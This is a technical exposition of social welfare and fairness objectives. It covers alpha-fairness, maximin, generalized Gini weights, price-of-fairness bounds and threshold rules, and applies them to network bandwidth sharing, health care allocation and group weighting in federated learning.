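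Maximin and the generalized Gini function keep a linear model linear, but if a linear program has an optimal solution, it has one at a corner of the feasible region, so its solutions tend to jump between corners. To get an intermediate solution with a generalized Gini objective, an analyst can set a minimum rate for the long flow or apply a concave function to the rates before weighting them. For example, with weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the long flow gets nothing, but taking square roots of the rates first gives it 0.308.

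### Longer routes

Two links are a mild test, because each unit given to the long flow takes only two units from the short flows. *Bandwidth sharing and admission control for elastic traffic* (Massoulié and Roberts, 2000) solves the case of $L$ links with one short flow on each. The total is largest, at $L$, when the long flow gets nothing. Proportional fairness gives the long flow $1/(L+1)$, and maximin still gives it 1/2, for a total of $(L+1)/2$. For any $\alpha > 0$, the same derivation gives the long flow $1/(1 + L^{1/\alpha})$.

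| Links | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 2$ | Sen's measure | Maximin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.50 |

With weights that add up to 1, the generalized Gini function gives the long flow 1/2 if $w_1$, the weight on the lowest flow, is above 1/2, and nothing if it is below. Sen's measure sets $w_1$ to 5/9 for three flows but 7/16 for four, so adding a third link cuts the long flow's rate from 1/2 to zero. With the Donaldson-Weymark weights, the long flow gets 1/2 across ten links only if $\delta$ is above 7.3. A value of $\delta$ that looks strongly egalitarian in a small test problem can have little effect in a larger one.

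The penalty form has the same problem. The long flow gets 1/2 only if $\lambda$ is above $(L-1)/(2\sqrt L)$, which is 1.42 for ten links. But the function is guaranteed to be monotone for eleven utilities only if $\lambda$ is at most 0.32. A $\lambda$ of 1.5 is harmless here because the short flows are never more than 0.32 standard deviations above the mean.

Massoulié and Roberts also allow several flows on each route. If the long flow competes with one short flow on the first link and three on the second, it gets 1/4 under maximin and 1/5 under proportional fairness. With three short flows on each link, it still gets 1/4 under maximin but only 1/7 under proportional fairness. The proportionally fair rate falls because it depends on all the short flows along the route, whereas the maximin rate depends only on the most crowded link.

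All of these comparisons hold the set of flows fixed. Massoulié and Roberts also consider transfers that arrive at random and leave when they finish. Under proportional fairness, the average time a long transfer takes grows linearly with the number of links. They estimate that under maximin it grows more slowly than the logarithm of that number. They conclude that in this network proportional fairness is preferable when the flows are fixed, and maximin when traffic is random. So comparing objectives on a fixed set of flows may give the wrong ranking for a system whose flows change over time.

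### How a bystander can change the choice

The generalized Gini function is not separable, so a third person can tip a choice between two others. To see where the choice flips, and which other functions share the problem, suppose two people can have (5, 8) or (4, 10). With weights of 5, 3 and 1, the scores are as follows:

| Third person has | Score with (5, 8) | Score with (4, 10) | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
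| 0 | 23 | 22 | (5, 8) |
| 100 | 149 | 150 | (4, 10) |

Choosing (5, 8) over (4, 10) gives the first person 1 more and the second person 2 less, which is better if the first person's weight is more than twice the second's. When the third person is worst off, the other two have weights of 3 and 1, a ratio of 3. When the third person is best off, the other two have weights of 5 and 3, and the ratio drops to 1.67. The better choice switches to (4, 10) when the third person's utility passes 9.5.

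The ranking under the two measures based on the standard deviation also depends on what the third person has. If the third person has 0, (5, 8) has the higher mean minus half the standard deviation, 2.68 against 2.61, and the lower CV. If the third person has 100, (4, 10) has the higher mean minus half the standard deviation, 16.05 against 15.62, and the lower CV. The maximin ranking never reverses, but the two allocations tie if the third person has 0.

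For any given $\alpha$, the alpha-fair choice is the same whatever positive utility the third person has. At $\alpha = 1$, (5, 8) and (4, 10) rank equally because $5 \times 8 = 4 \times 10$. (4, 10) ranks higher at every lower $\alpha$ and (5, 8) at every higher one.

This has consequences for how to run a network. Add a fourth flow to the two-link network, alone on a separate link of capacity $c$. It shares nothing with the other three flows, so alpha-fairness gives those three the same rates as before. Under Sen's measure, whose weights for four people are in the ratio 7 : 5 : 3 : 1, the long flow's rate depends on $c$:

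| Capacity of the separate link | Long flow's rate |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 or less | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 or more | 0 |

When $c = 0.75$, raising the long flow's rate from zero at first improves the objective, because the long flow has a weight of 7 while the short flows, as the two best-off, have weights of 3 and 1. Once the short flows' rates fall to 0.75, any further loss would put them below the fourth flow and raise their weights to 5 and 3. These add up to 8, which is more than 7, so the long flow's rate stops at 0.25. Someone who cares about relative standing could argue that the short flows deserve more priority when a faster flow is around, but the resulting loss falls on the long flow, which is still the slowest.

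*Lower Bounds for the Fair Resource Allocation Problem* uses the separability of alpha-fairness to reduce the size of the problem. It proves that we can find one flow's optimal rate by fixing the flows that share no link with it at their optimal rates, dropping those flows from the objective, and solving for the rest. With a generalized Gini objective, we would still need to know where the dropped flows stand in the ranking.

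Other weights do not solve the problem. A generalized Gini function for three people is separable only if all its weights are equal, which makes it the sum. To prove this, let person 1 be worse off than person 2, and consider a trade in which person 1 gains $x$ and person 2 loses $y$, both small enough that nobody changes rank. The change in the score depends on where person 3 is:

| Position of person 3 | Change in the score |
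| --- | --- |
| Above both | $w_1 x - w_2 y$ |
| Between them | $w_1 x - w_3 y$ |
| Below both | $w_2 x - w_3 y$ |

Separability requires the three changes to have the same sign for all $x$ and $y$.

1. If all weights are positive, the ratios $w_1/w_2$, $w_1/w_3$ and $w_2/w_3$ must all equal the same number $r$. But $w_1/w_3$ is the product of the other two, so $r = r^2$. Hence $r = 1$, and the weights are equal.
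2. If $w_3 = 0$, every trade raises the score when person 3 is in between, however large $y$ is relative to $x$. The same must hold when person 3 is above both, which forces $w_2 = 0$. Then no trade changes the score when person 3 is below both, a contradiction.

With more than three people, the same argument applies to any three neighboring ranks.

The equation $r = r^2$ also has the solution $r = 0$, which gives absolute priority to the better-off person (leximax). In the limit, $r = \infty$ satisfies it too, and gives absolute priority to the worse-off person (leximin). *Equity Principles and Interpersonal Comparison of Well-being* (Sakamoto, 2020) uses essentially this argument to give a short proof of a theorem from Deschamps and Gevers (1978). By that theorem, for three or more people, a symmetric, separable rule that satisfies strong Pareto and doesn't depend on the common unit or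 zero must be leximin, leximax or the sum, possibly with a rule for breaking the sum's ties.

### Which axioms can hold together

The table compares the functions on six conditions. A function is *strictly monotone* if it satisfies strong Pareto. It satisfies *strict transfers* if it rises after every Pigou-Dalton transfer smaller than the gap between the two people. It satisfies *common scaling* if its ranking stays the same when we multiply everyone's utility by the same positive number, and *common shift* if its ranking stays the same when we add the same number to everyone's utility.

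| Function | Strictly monotone | Strict transfers | Separable | Continuous | Common scaling | Common shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Alpha-fairness, $\alpha > 0$ | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Generalized Gini, positive falling weights | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Leximin | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Maximin | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
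| Mean minus $\lambda\sigma$, $0 < \lambda < 1/\sqrt{n-1}$ | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Minus the CV | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no |

Maximin does satisfy the weak versions of the first two conditions, since its score never falls after a gain or a transfer.

No row has "yes" six times, and for three or more people no symmetric function can have all six properties. Symmetry, continuity and separability lead to a sum $\sum_i \phi(u_i)$, as in the derivation of alpha-fairness. If adding the same amount $a$ to every $u_i$ leaves every ranking unchanged, $\phi'(u+a)/\phi'(u)$ can depend only on $a$, so $\phi'(u)$ is proportional to $e^{-\kappa u}$ for some constant $\kappa$. If a common change of unit also leaves every ranking unchanged, $\kappa$ must be 0. The score is then the plain sum, which doesn't respond to transfers. Giving up monotonicity wouldn't help, because the argument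 never requires $\phi$ to be increasing.

The conflict disappears with two people. Separability then requires nothing beyond monotonicity, and a generalized Gini function with weights of 2/3 and 1/3 meets all six conditions. Comparing fairness measures on only two users or two groups can therefore miss a difference that appears when a third is added.

With three or more people, an analyst has to give up something:

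- Without strict transfers, the sum remains.
- Without common shift, alpha-fairness is available.
- Without common scaling, there is the sum of $-e^{-\kappa u_i}$ with $\kappa > 0$, which economists call the Kolm-Pollak function.
- Without separability, the generalized Gini function and the mean minus $\lambda\sigma$ qualify.
- Without continuity, there is leximin, or the sum with a rule that favors equality among ties.

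Sakamoto considers separability the least legitimate of these conditions and replaces it with *rank-separability*: if two sorted vectors have the same value at some rank, that value does not affect the choice between them. In the example with the third person, moving them from 0 to 3 cannot change the choice because they stay at the bottom, but moving them from the bottom to the top can. With continuity, the other conditions then lead to the generalized Gini function. Without it, they also allow mixtures, such as a rule that compares the lowest utility first and breaks ties with a weighted sum of the others.

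Hammond equity, strong Pareto and continuity are also incompatible. By strong Pareto, (1, 3) is better than (1, 2). By Hammond equity, (1.01, 2) is at least as good as (1, 3), and so is (x, 2) for any x slightly above 1. Continuity then implies that (1, 2) is at least as good as (1, 3), a contradiction. Sakamoto also proves that for four or more people, no continuous rule can strictly favor the worse-off person in every such conflict, even if it is allowed to violate the Pareto conditions. Maximin avoids the contradiction because it is indifferent between (1, 2) and (1, 3).

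Common shift is the condition that alpha-fairness fails, and it matters in the network too. Suppose each of the three flows also receives a rate of 1 through another connection. Proportional fairness applied to the total rates then maximizes

$$\log(1+t) + 2\log(2-t),$$

and the long flow's share of the two links drops from 1/3 to zero. At $\alpha = 2$ it drops from 0.414 to 0.243. Maximin and the generalized Gini function give the same shares as before. Whether the drop is a fault depends on whether the extra connection really makes the long flow better off. If it does, there is a case for giving the long flow less priority on the shared links.

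*Can Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Show Compassion* (Sakamoto 2021) argues that the usual scale conditions confuse a change in people's well-being with a change in the numbers that describe it. If a dollar is worth 100 yen, scoring incomes in dollars with a concave function $g(u)$ gives the same ranking as scoring them in yen with $g(0.01u)$. Similarly, if a satisfaction rating is relabeled from 1–5 to 0–4, the fix is to add 1 before applying alpha-fairness. The ranking then stays the same, so an analyst can use alpha-fairness on such a scale without contradiction, but this does not explain why 0 on the original scale was the right starting point.

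## Setting how much total utility to give up

Favoring an even spread usually lowers total utility, and a parameter sets how much: $\alpha$ for alpha-fairness, $\delta$ for the Donaldson-Weymark weights, $\lambda$ for a penalty on inequality. Chen and Hooker argue that these parameters have no clear meaning outside their formulas. A hospital board can't say whether its parameter should be 1 or 2, but it can say how much waste it would tolerate to help a worse-off patient, or what share of the total it would give up. We can calculate the parameter from either answer.

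### The leaky bucket

In 1975 the economist Arthur Okun imagined carrying money from the rich to the poor in a leaky bucket, and asked how much could leak before the transfer stopped being worthwhile. Suppose person $j$ has $r$ times the utility of person $i$. We take a small amount of utility from $j$, and a fraction $s$ of it reaches $i$. Under alpha-fairness a unit for $i$ counts $r^\alpha$ times as much as a unit for $j$, so the transfer raises the score exactly when $s > r^{-\alpha}$. The largest fraction we can accept losing is therefore $1 - r^{-\alpha}$.

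| Better-off person has | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 times as much | 5% | 9% | 17% |
| 2 times as much | 29% | 50% | 75% |
| 10 times as much | 68% | 90% | 99% |

Solving for the parameter gives $\alpha = \log(1/s)/\log r$. A board that tolerates a 60% loss when one patient has twice as much as another has $\alpha = 1.32$, so it should tolerate a 95% loss when the ratio is ten. If it accepts a loss of at most 80% at that ratio, that answer implies $\alpha = 0.70$, and no single $\alpha$ fits both answers. The practical choice is to ask about the ratios that occur in the problem.

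The formula holds only for small transfers, so asking about a large one can distort the answer. At $\alpha = 1$, moving 5 units from someone with 20 to someone with 10 is worthwhile only if at least 3.33 arrive. The largest acceptable loss is therefore 33%, not the 50% that the formula gives. The question must also use the same unit as the utilities. If people answer in dollars and the model takes the square root of income as utility, an answer of $\alpha = 1.32$ corresponds to $\alpha = 1.64$ in the model.

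Under the GGF, a unit at rank $k$ counts $w_k$, so a transfer from rank $k$ to a lower rank $j$ raises the score when

$$s > \frac{w_k}{w_j}.$$

With Sen's weights for three people, 5 : 3 : 1, a transfer to the worst-off person can lose up to 80% if it comes from the best-off person and up to 40% if it comes from the middle person. These limits depend only on rank, so they are the same for (1, 5, 12) and (5.9, 6, 6.1), and many people will find them hard to accept in the second case. In a large group, the Donaldson-Weymark weight of someone with a fraction $p$ of the group below them is proportional to $(1-p)^{\delta-1}$. A transfer from the 80th percentile to the 20th is then acceptable if at least a fraction $0.25^{\delta-1}$ of it arrives. Setting $\delta = 1.5$ allows a 50% loss on this transfer, while Sen's measure ($\delta = 2$) allows 75%.

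The same test works for the mean minus $\lambda$ standard deviations. A transfer from someone one standard deviation above the mean to someone one standard deviation below it must deliver at least a fraction $(1-\lambda)/(1+\lambda)$ of the amount taken. A tolerated loss of 50% gives $\lambda = 1/3$, which guarantees monotonicity, and so rules out leveling down, only for groups of up to ten people. The largest $\lambda$ that keeps this guarantee shrinks as the group grows. With a hundred people it is 0.10, which corresponds to a tolerated loss of only 18%.

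Chen and Hooker also doubt that anyone can choose a sensible $\lambda$ for the mixture

$$(1-\lambda)\sum_i u_i + \lambda \min_i u_i.$$

In the mixture, a unit for the worst-off person counts 1 and a unit for anyone else counts $1-\lambda$, so $\lambda$ is the largest fraction we accept losing from the bucket when we transfer to the worst-off. But we accept no loss in transfers between any two other people.

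### The price of fairness

The bucket test concerns one small transfer. A manager usually wants to know how much of the total the whole solution costs. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, in *The Price of Fairness*, defined this cost as the share of the largest possible total that a fair solution loses. In 2011 they published upper limits on it that depend only on the number of people $n$:

$$\text{proportional fairness: } 1 - \frac{2\sqrt n - 1}{n}, \qquad \text{maximin: } 1 - \frac{4n}{(n+1)^2}.$$

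The limits assume that the feasible set is convex, closed and bounded, that utilities are not negative, and that every person could reach the same maximum utility if the allocation ignored everyone else's utility.

Their argument for proportional fairness starts from the percentage-change test. Scale utilities so that everyone's maximum is 1, and let $x$ be the proportionally fair vector. No feasible $u$ has a positive sum of percentage changes from $x$, and rearranging gives

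$$\sum_i \frac{u_i}{n x_i} \leq 1.$$

So every feasible vector fits a budget of 1 in which a unit for person $i$ costs $1/(n x_i)$. Since person $i$ can reach a utility of 1, this cost is at most 1. In the worst case, $y$ people cost only $1/y$ each and the others cost 1. The sum is then largest when the $y$ cheap people get 1 each and the rest get nothing, for a total of $y$. Proportional fairness gives the cheap people $y/n$ each and the others $1/n$ each. The share of the total that it keeps is

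$$\frac{y^2 + (n - y)}{n\,y} = \frac{y}{n} + \frac{1}{y} - \frac{1}{n},$$

which is smallest at $y = \sqrt n$, where it gives the formula above.

When $\sqrt n$ is not a whole number, no problem reaches this limit. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) finds the exact worst-case loss. For three or more people, it comes from rounding $\sqrt n$ up or down, whichever gives the larger loss. For two people, it is $(2-\sqrt 3)/4$.

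| People | Proportional fairness, 2011 limit | Proportional fairness, exact | Maximin, exact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 8.6% | 6.7% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 17.9% | 16.7% | 25% |
| 4 | 25% | 25% | 36% |
| 5 | 30.6% | 30% | 44.4% |
| 10 | 46.8% | 46.7% | 66.9% |
| 100 | 81% | 81% | 96.1% |

The network with one long and two short flows meets all the assumptions, since each flow can reach a rate of 1 alone. Its largest possible total is 2. Maximin yields a total of 1.5, which gives up 25%, and proportional fairness yields 5/3, which gives up 16.7%. Under these assumptions, both losses are the largest possible for three people.

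On a longer line with ten links and a single long flow, maximin loses 45% of total utility, while the most it can lose with eleven people is 69%. To reach that limit, Bertsimas and colleagues add long flows as well as links. With six links, six short flows and five long ones, everyone gets 1/6 under maximin, and the total falls from 6 to 1.83, a loss of 69%.

Both main assumptions matter a great deal. Suppose a decision maker must choose among the utility pairs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.01, 0.01). Maximin and maximizing the product of utilities both lead to the last option, which loses 98% of the total utility, even with only two people. If the decision maker may toss a coin between the first two options, each person expects 0.5 and no total utility is lost, although one of them still ends up with zero.

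Unequal maximums have a similar effect. In the tutoring example, user 2 gains ten times as many marks from the hour as user 1. Proportional fairness splits the hour evenly, for a total of 5.5 marks instead of 10. It therefore loses 45% of the total, which equals the limit in *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* for two people with maximums of 10 and 1. Bertsimas and colleagues divide each person's utility by its maximum before they apply maximin, which also splits the hour evenly. Maximin on the raw marks gives each user 0.91 marks and loses 82%.

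### Choosing α from the limits

The same three researchers extended the analysis to every $\alpha > 0$. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, prove under the same assumptions that the price of fairness is at most

$$1 - \min_{1 \leq x \leq n} \frac{x^{1+1/\alpha} + n - x}{x^{1+1/\alpha} + (n-x)\,x}.$$

They also define a *price of efficiency*, which is how far the lowest utility falls below the best attainable minimum, as a share of that minimum. For four people, their formulas give these worst cases:

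| $\alpha$ | Loss of total utility | Loss of the lowest utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 83% |
| 1 | 25% | 56% |
| 2 | 30% | 32% |
| $\to \infty$ | 36% | 0% |

They suggest that a manager use such numbers either by setting a tolerance or by picking the $\alpha$ at which the two losses are about equal, which is near 2 for four people. For a manager who tolerates a 20% loss of the total, they read $\alpha \approx 1$ off their graph. But the formula gives a limit of 25% at $\alpha = 1$, and the limit falls to 20% only when $\alpha$ is lowered to about 0.6.

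They also argue that with four people only values of $\alpha$ between about 0.5 and 2 are worth considering. Above 2, they say, the total has little left to lose, so one might as well use maximin, and below 0.5 one might as well maximize the sum. The advice about values above 2 rests on the worst-case loss, which is only 6 percentage points higher for maximin than for $\alpha = 2$. The difference can be larger in a particular problem. For example, on a line of three links with one long flow and a short flow on each link, $\alpha = 2$ loses 24% of the total and maximin loses 33%. The advice about values below 0.5 depends on how much the decision maker minds someone getting nothing, which can happen when maximizing the sum but not with $\alpha = 0.5$.

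Their reason for relying on worst cases, rather than solving past problems at several values of $\alpha$ and comparing the results, comes from air traffic. When bad weather cuts capacity, the US aviation regulator has to ration landing slots among airlines. The airlines would quarrel over which past days to use for calibration, and a limit that holds for every day avoids this.

They also tested the method on data for four large airlines, 54 airports and about 4,000 flights a day, measuring each airline's utility as the minutes of delay it saved compared with current practice. On two days of severe weather, maximizing total savings cut delay by roughly 10%, but some airlines saved nothing. Maximin gave all four nearly equal savings and reduced the total by a fairly small amount. A worst-case limit can thus be far too pessimistic for a particular application. Someone who solves the same kind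 of problem every week with undisputed data will learn more from the actual losses than from the limit.

### Priority up to a threshold

A different approach replaces the exponent with an amount of utility. Williams and Cookson proposed a rule for two people in 2000, with a threshold $\Delta$:

$$W(u_1, u_2) = 2\min(u_1, u_2) + \max\bigl(\Delta,\; |u_1 - u_2|\bigr).$$

When the gap between the two people's utilities is at least $\Delta$, the score is the sum of the two utilities. When the gap is smaller, only the lower utility affects the score.

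The motive is medical. We should put the sicker patient first, but not at unlimited cost to the other, and a gap that stays very wide suggests that the sicker patient is very expensive to help. Hooker and Williams extended the rule to $n$ people in 2012:

$$W(u) = (n-1)\Delta + n\,u_{(1)} + \sum_i \max\bigl(0,\; u_i - u_{(1)} - \Delta\bigr).$$

Everyone within $\Delta$ of the worst-off person counts as if they had the lowest utility, and everyone else counts at their own utility. At $\Delta = 0$ the measure is the sum of utilities, and for a large enough $\Delta$ it is maximin.

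Chen and Hooker argue that $\Delta$ is easier to explain than $\alpha$ because it is in the same unit as utility and has a meaning apart from the formula: people within $\Delta$ of the lowest are disadvantaged enough to deserve priority. The claim holds up well for large choices. An equal split scores higher than an option in which everyone except the worst-off person is more than $\Delta$ ahead, provided the equal split gives up less than $(n-1)\Delta$ of total utility. So $\Delta$ is the amount of total utility, per person other than the worst-off, that we may give up for equality. In the three-flow network, equal rates lower the total by 0.5 and there are two flows besides the worst-off one, so the solution switches to equal rates at $\Delta = 0.25$. The switch comes at 0.45 with ten links and never above 0.5, however long the line. This threshold is much steadier than Sen's weights, which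 drop the long flow as soon as there is a third link.

The threshold rule does less well on the leaky-bucket test. With two people and $\Delta = 5$, suppose the worse-off person has 10. If the other has 14, a transfer raises the score however much leaks out. If the other has 16, no leak is acceptable. Most people would tolerate more waste when the gap is wider, but for small transfers this rule tolerates less. In larger groups, the acceptable loss on a transfer to the worst-off person from someone beyond the threshold is $1 - 1/t$, where $t$ is the number of people within $\Delta$ of the lowest, including the worst-off person. With $t = 400$, it is 99.75%. A board that has agreed on $\Delta$ has not necessarily agreed to that loss. The threshold also needs updating when the scale of utilities changes, for instance when inflation doubles all incomes, whereas $\alpha$ does not.

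Chen and Hooker point out that the rule gives no separate weight to people within the threshold. With $\Delta = 3$, the vectors (0, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 3) both score 6. Chen and Hooker also note that the rule can violate the Pigou-Dalton condition with three people, although a survey had stated otherwise. Moving one unit from the third person to the second changes (0, 1, 5) to (0, 2, 4) and lowers the score from 8 to 7. The rule does satisfy the weaker condition of Chateauneuf and Moyes.

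Their repair is based on leximin. They maximize the Hooker-Williams function only to determine the lowest utility. Then they hold that utility fixed and maximize a second function, which gives the second-lowest person a weight of $n-1$ if that person is within the threshold and gives anyone beyond the threshold a weight of 1. They continue up the ranking until the next person is beyond the threshold. In the example, the second function gives (0, 1, 5) a value of 4 and (0, 2, 4) a value of 5, so the procedure selects the more even vector. Each function in the series can still violate Pigou-Dalton in other cases. The method took from a fraction of a second to 18 seconds for each value of $\Delta$ on problems of realistic size in health care and emergency shelter planning.

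### Surveys and past decisions

One person's answer to the bucket question is a weak basis for a public policy. Analysts can put the question to a panel, at several ratios, and convert each answer into an $\alpha$. If three members would accept losses of 30%, 50% and 75% at a ratio of two, their values of $\alpha$ are about 0.5, 1 and 2. The spread is as informative as the middle value because it shows the range of objectives that panel members support.

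Past decisions can also help set $\alpha$, since each one limits its possible values. An official who chose (4, 5, 6) over (1, 5, 12) acted as if $\alpha$ were above 0.51. If the same official chose (2, 8, 8) over (3, 4, 11), $\alpha$ would also have to be below about 0.78. With many decisions, some will conflict. The analyst can then estimate the $\alpha$ that makes the full set of decisions most probable, treating choices as less predictable when the options have nearly equal social welfare.

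A record like this may not be enough to determine which family of functions to use. The Donaldson-Weymark weights also fit the same two choices for any $\delta$ between 1.4 and 3.7. To tell the two families apart, we need decisions that differ only in the utility of a third person whom the choice doesn't affect, since only under a GGF can that person's utility change the choice. A fitted function will also reproduce any favoritism or error in the old decisions.

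### A few policies that cover every exponent

Sundar and colleagues describe a common practice for when people can't agree on $\alpha$, which is to solve the problem at several values, compute a fairness index for each solution and see which looks satisfactory. The choice of values is arbitrary. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) gives a systematic method for policies that act over time and affect several groups. It finds a *portfolio*, a small set of policies such that, for every $\alpha \geq 0$, at least one achieves a given share, say 90%, of the best possible equally distributed equivalent.

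A few allocations may be enough. In the three-flow network, no single allocation covers every $\alpha$ from the sum to maximin at the 90% level, but two together do, one giving the long flow 0.20 and the other 0.45.

The algorithm works from maximin toward the sum:

1. It starts at a high $\alpha$, where the best policy is already close enough to optimal for every higher value. For twelve groups and a 90% target, this is about 24.6.
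2. It searches for the lowest $\alpha$ down to which that policy is certain to stay within the target.
3. It finds the best policy at that $\alpha$ and repeats until it reaches zero.

The search in step 2 can cover an interval of $\alpha$ values by checking only its ends, because the equally distributed equivalent of a fixed policy never decreases as $\alpha$ falls. If the policy's score at the high end is at least 90% of the best score at the low end, it meets the target throughout the interval. The portfolio's size grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the highest and lowest possible rewards, and the guarantee does not depend on the number of groups.

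Kim and colleagues tested this on a simulated taxi serving four routes, simulated disaster aid to twelve groups of neighborhoods, and data from an Indian health program that decides which mothers get a call from a health worker. The table compares the worst share of the optimum over a grid of exponents with the average result for the same number of policies optimized at random exponents.

| Problem | Policies | Portfolio | Random exponents | Optimizations needed |
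| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disaster aid | 1 | 0.706 | 0.647 | 2 |
| Disaster aid | 4 | 0.998 | 0.888 | 43 |
| Health calls | 1 | 0.924 | 0.716 | 2 |
| Health calls | 7 | 1.000 | 0.953 | 69 |
| Taxi | 3 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 44 |
| Taxi | 10 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 144 |

The number of optimizations, in the last column, is the main computational burden, since each one may mean training a policy from scratch. In these tests the researchers chose from a finite set of pre-trained policies. A simpler version, which splits whichever interval looks worst covered, needs only one optimization per policy. It reached 0.990 with seven policies for the health calls but stayed at 0.921 for disaster aid, even with five. The guarantee also assumes that each optimization finds the true optimum. A taxi portfolio of eight policies with a target of 0.90 reached only 0.87, probably because the learning algorithm did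 not find the optimum.

A portfolio leaves the final choice open but gives people specific policies to compare. With a looser target of 0.60, the health program's portfolio has three policies, and the staff can compare how each one treats mothers of different ages and levels of education. If a panel's answers to the bucket question all lie between 0.5 and 2, the staff can also drop any policy that is needed only outside that range.

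## Training one model for several groups

When one model serves several groups of people, such as speakers of different languages, each group's utility depends on the model's parameters, which training adjusts in many small steps. Training therefore changes the utilities only indirectly, whereas a solver can set a patient's treatment or a network flow's rate directly. A welfare function in the training objective changes how much each group counts in each step.

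### Welfare gradients as group weights

Write $u_i(\theta)$ for the utility of group $i$ when the model has parameters $\theta$. The gradient $\nabla u_i$ is the direction in which a small change to $\theta$ raises $u_i$ fastest. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla W = \sum_i \frac{\partial W}{\partial u_i}\, \nabla u_i.$$

So each training step follows a weighted sum of the directions that help each group, with weights $\partial W/\partial u_i$. These are the marginal weights from the earlier sections: $u_i^{-\alpha}$ for alpha-fairness, the rank weight for the GGF, 1 for the worst-off group and 0 for the others for maximin, and $(1 - \lambda z_i)/n$ for the mean minus $\lambda$ standard deviations, where $z_i$ is how many standard deviations group $i$ is above the mean. The table gives the weights for three groups with utilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, rescaled to add up to 1.

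| Objective | Group at 0.2 | Group at 0.5 | Group at 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Alpha-fairness, $\alpha = 1$ | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Alpha-fairness, $\alpha = 2$ | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| GGF, Sen's weights | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Maximin | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean minus $0.5\sigma$ | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Mean minus $\sigma$ | 0.74 | 0.33 | −0.07 |

In the last row, each step subtracts the direction that helps the third group, so that group's utility falls unless the changes that help the other two groups also help it. With these utilities, the third group's weight turns negative once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.82. Negative weights are more dangerous in training than in a network with fixed capacity, because a model can almost always get worse at something. An engineer who wants to keep the penalty can replace negative weights with zero.

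The weights change as the utilities change. If training raises the first group's utility from 0.2 to 0.4, the group's weight at $\alpha = 1$ falls from 0.61 to 0.43, while its GGF weight stays at 0.56 until its utility passes the second group's.

Training on a pooled data set also multiplies each group's weight by its share $p_i$ of the data. Suppose 90% of the data come from a group with a utility of 0.8 and 10% from a group with a utility of 0.2. At $\alpha = 1$ the weights are $0.9/0.8 \approx 1.13$ and $0.1/0.2 = 0.5$, so the large, well-served group still has more than twice the influence. The two weights are equal only at $\alpha \approx 1.58$. Weighting by data share is defensible if the shares are proportional to the number of people in each group, but they often reflect whom the developers could easily recruit.

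Chen and Hooker suggest combining welfare with the usual objective by minimizing the prediction loss minus $\lambda$ times the welfare of the resulting decisions. Alternatively, one can train a predictor for accuracy alone, then use its predictions to choose the decisions that maximize welfare. This avoids reweighting the groups, but it works only when the predictions are used to allocate something, such as bank loans.

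### Powers of losses in federated learning

Much of the early work on training one model for several groups comes from federated learning, in which many devices, or "clients", train a shared model without sending their data elsewhere. The standard method minimizes the average loss, a measure of error, with each client weighted by its share of the data. *Agnostic Federated Learning* (2019) assumed instead that the model's future users are an unknown mixture of the clients' populations, and minimized the loss under the worst possible mixture. The worst mixture is entirely the client with the highest loss, so the method is maximin with utility equal to minus the loss. *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* (2026) also treats the mixture as unknown, because it may differ from the clients' shares of the data.

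A few months after the agnostic method, Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, proposed a compromise between the average and the worst client. With $f_i$ for client $i$'s loss, they minimize

$$\sum_i \frac{p_i}{q+1}\, f_i^{\,q+1},$$

which gives client $i$ the weight $p_i f_i^{\,q}$. At $q = 0$ this is the average loss, and a very large $q$ approaches the agnostic method. In their experiments it cut the variance of accuracy across devices by 45% on average, while the mean accuracy stayed the same. Because the mean did not fall, the lower variance is not simply leveling down. A higher $q$ also changes how large a training step is safe, so they derived a formula that lets an engineer tune the step size once, at $q = 0$, and reuse it.

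Li and colleagues took the idea from alpha-fairness, but the two objectives behave differently. Zhang, Malekmohammadi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional Fairness in Federated Learning*, call the method an analogy because it replaces utilities with losses and $\alpha$ with $-q$. The table shows the effect when the loss is the error rate, so that accuracy is 1 minus the loss. It gives the weight of the worse-off of two equally large groups as a multiple of the other group's weight.

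| Accuracy of the two groups | Alpha-fairness on accuracy, $\alpha = 1$ | Power of error rates, $q = 1$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% and 10% | 10 | 1.1 |
| 90% and 99% | 1.1 | 10 |

Powers of losses distinguish sharply between two groups that the model serves well but barely between two groups that it serves badly. Someone who chose $\alpha = 1$ by asking which trade-offs in accuracy are acceptable therefore can't assume that $q = 1$ expresses the same preference.

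No allowed value of $q$ gives proportional fairness either. Setting $q = -1$ would minimize the product of the losses, which favors uneven losses. Zhang and colleagues instead define utility as $M - f_i$, where $M$ is a constant larger than the losses, and maximize $\sum_i p_i \log(M - f_i)$. The weight is then $p_i/(M - f_i)$. For three equally large groups with losses of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, $M = 1$ gives normalized weights of 0.61, 0.24 and 0.15, and $M = 5$ gives 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31. The choice of $M$ therefore sets the zero of the utility scale and, through it, the strength of the preference for equality. The logarithm is undefined for a loss above $M$, so Zhang and colleagues use a fix modeled on the Huber loss, which replaces a steep curve with a straight line beyond some point.

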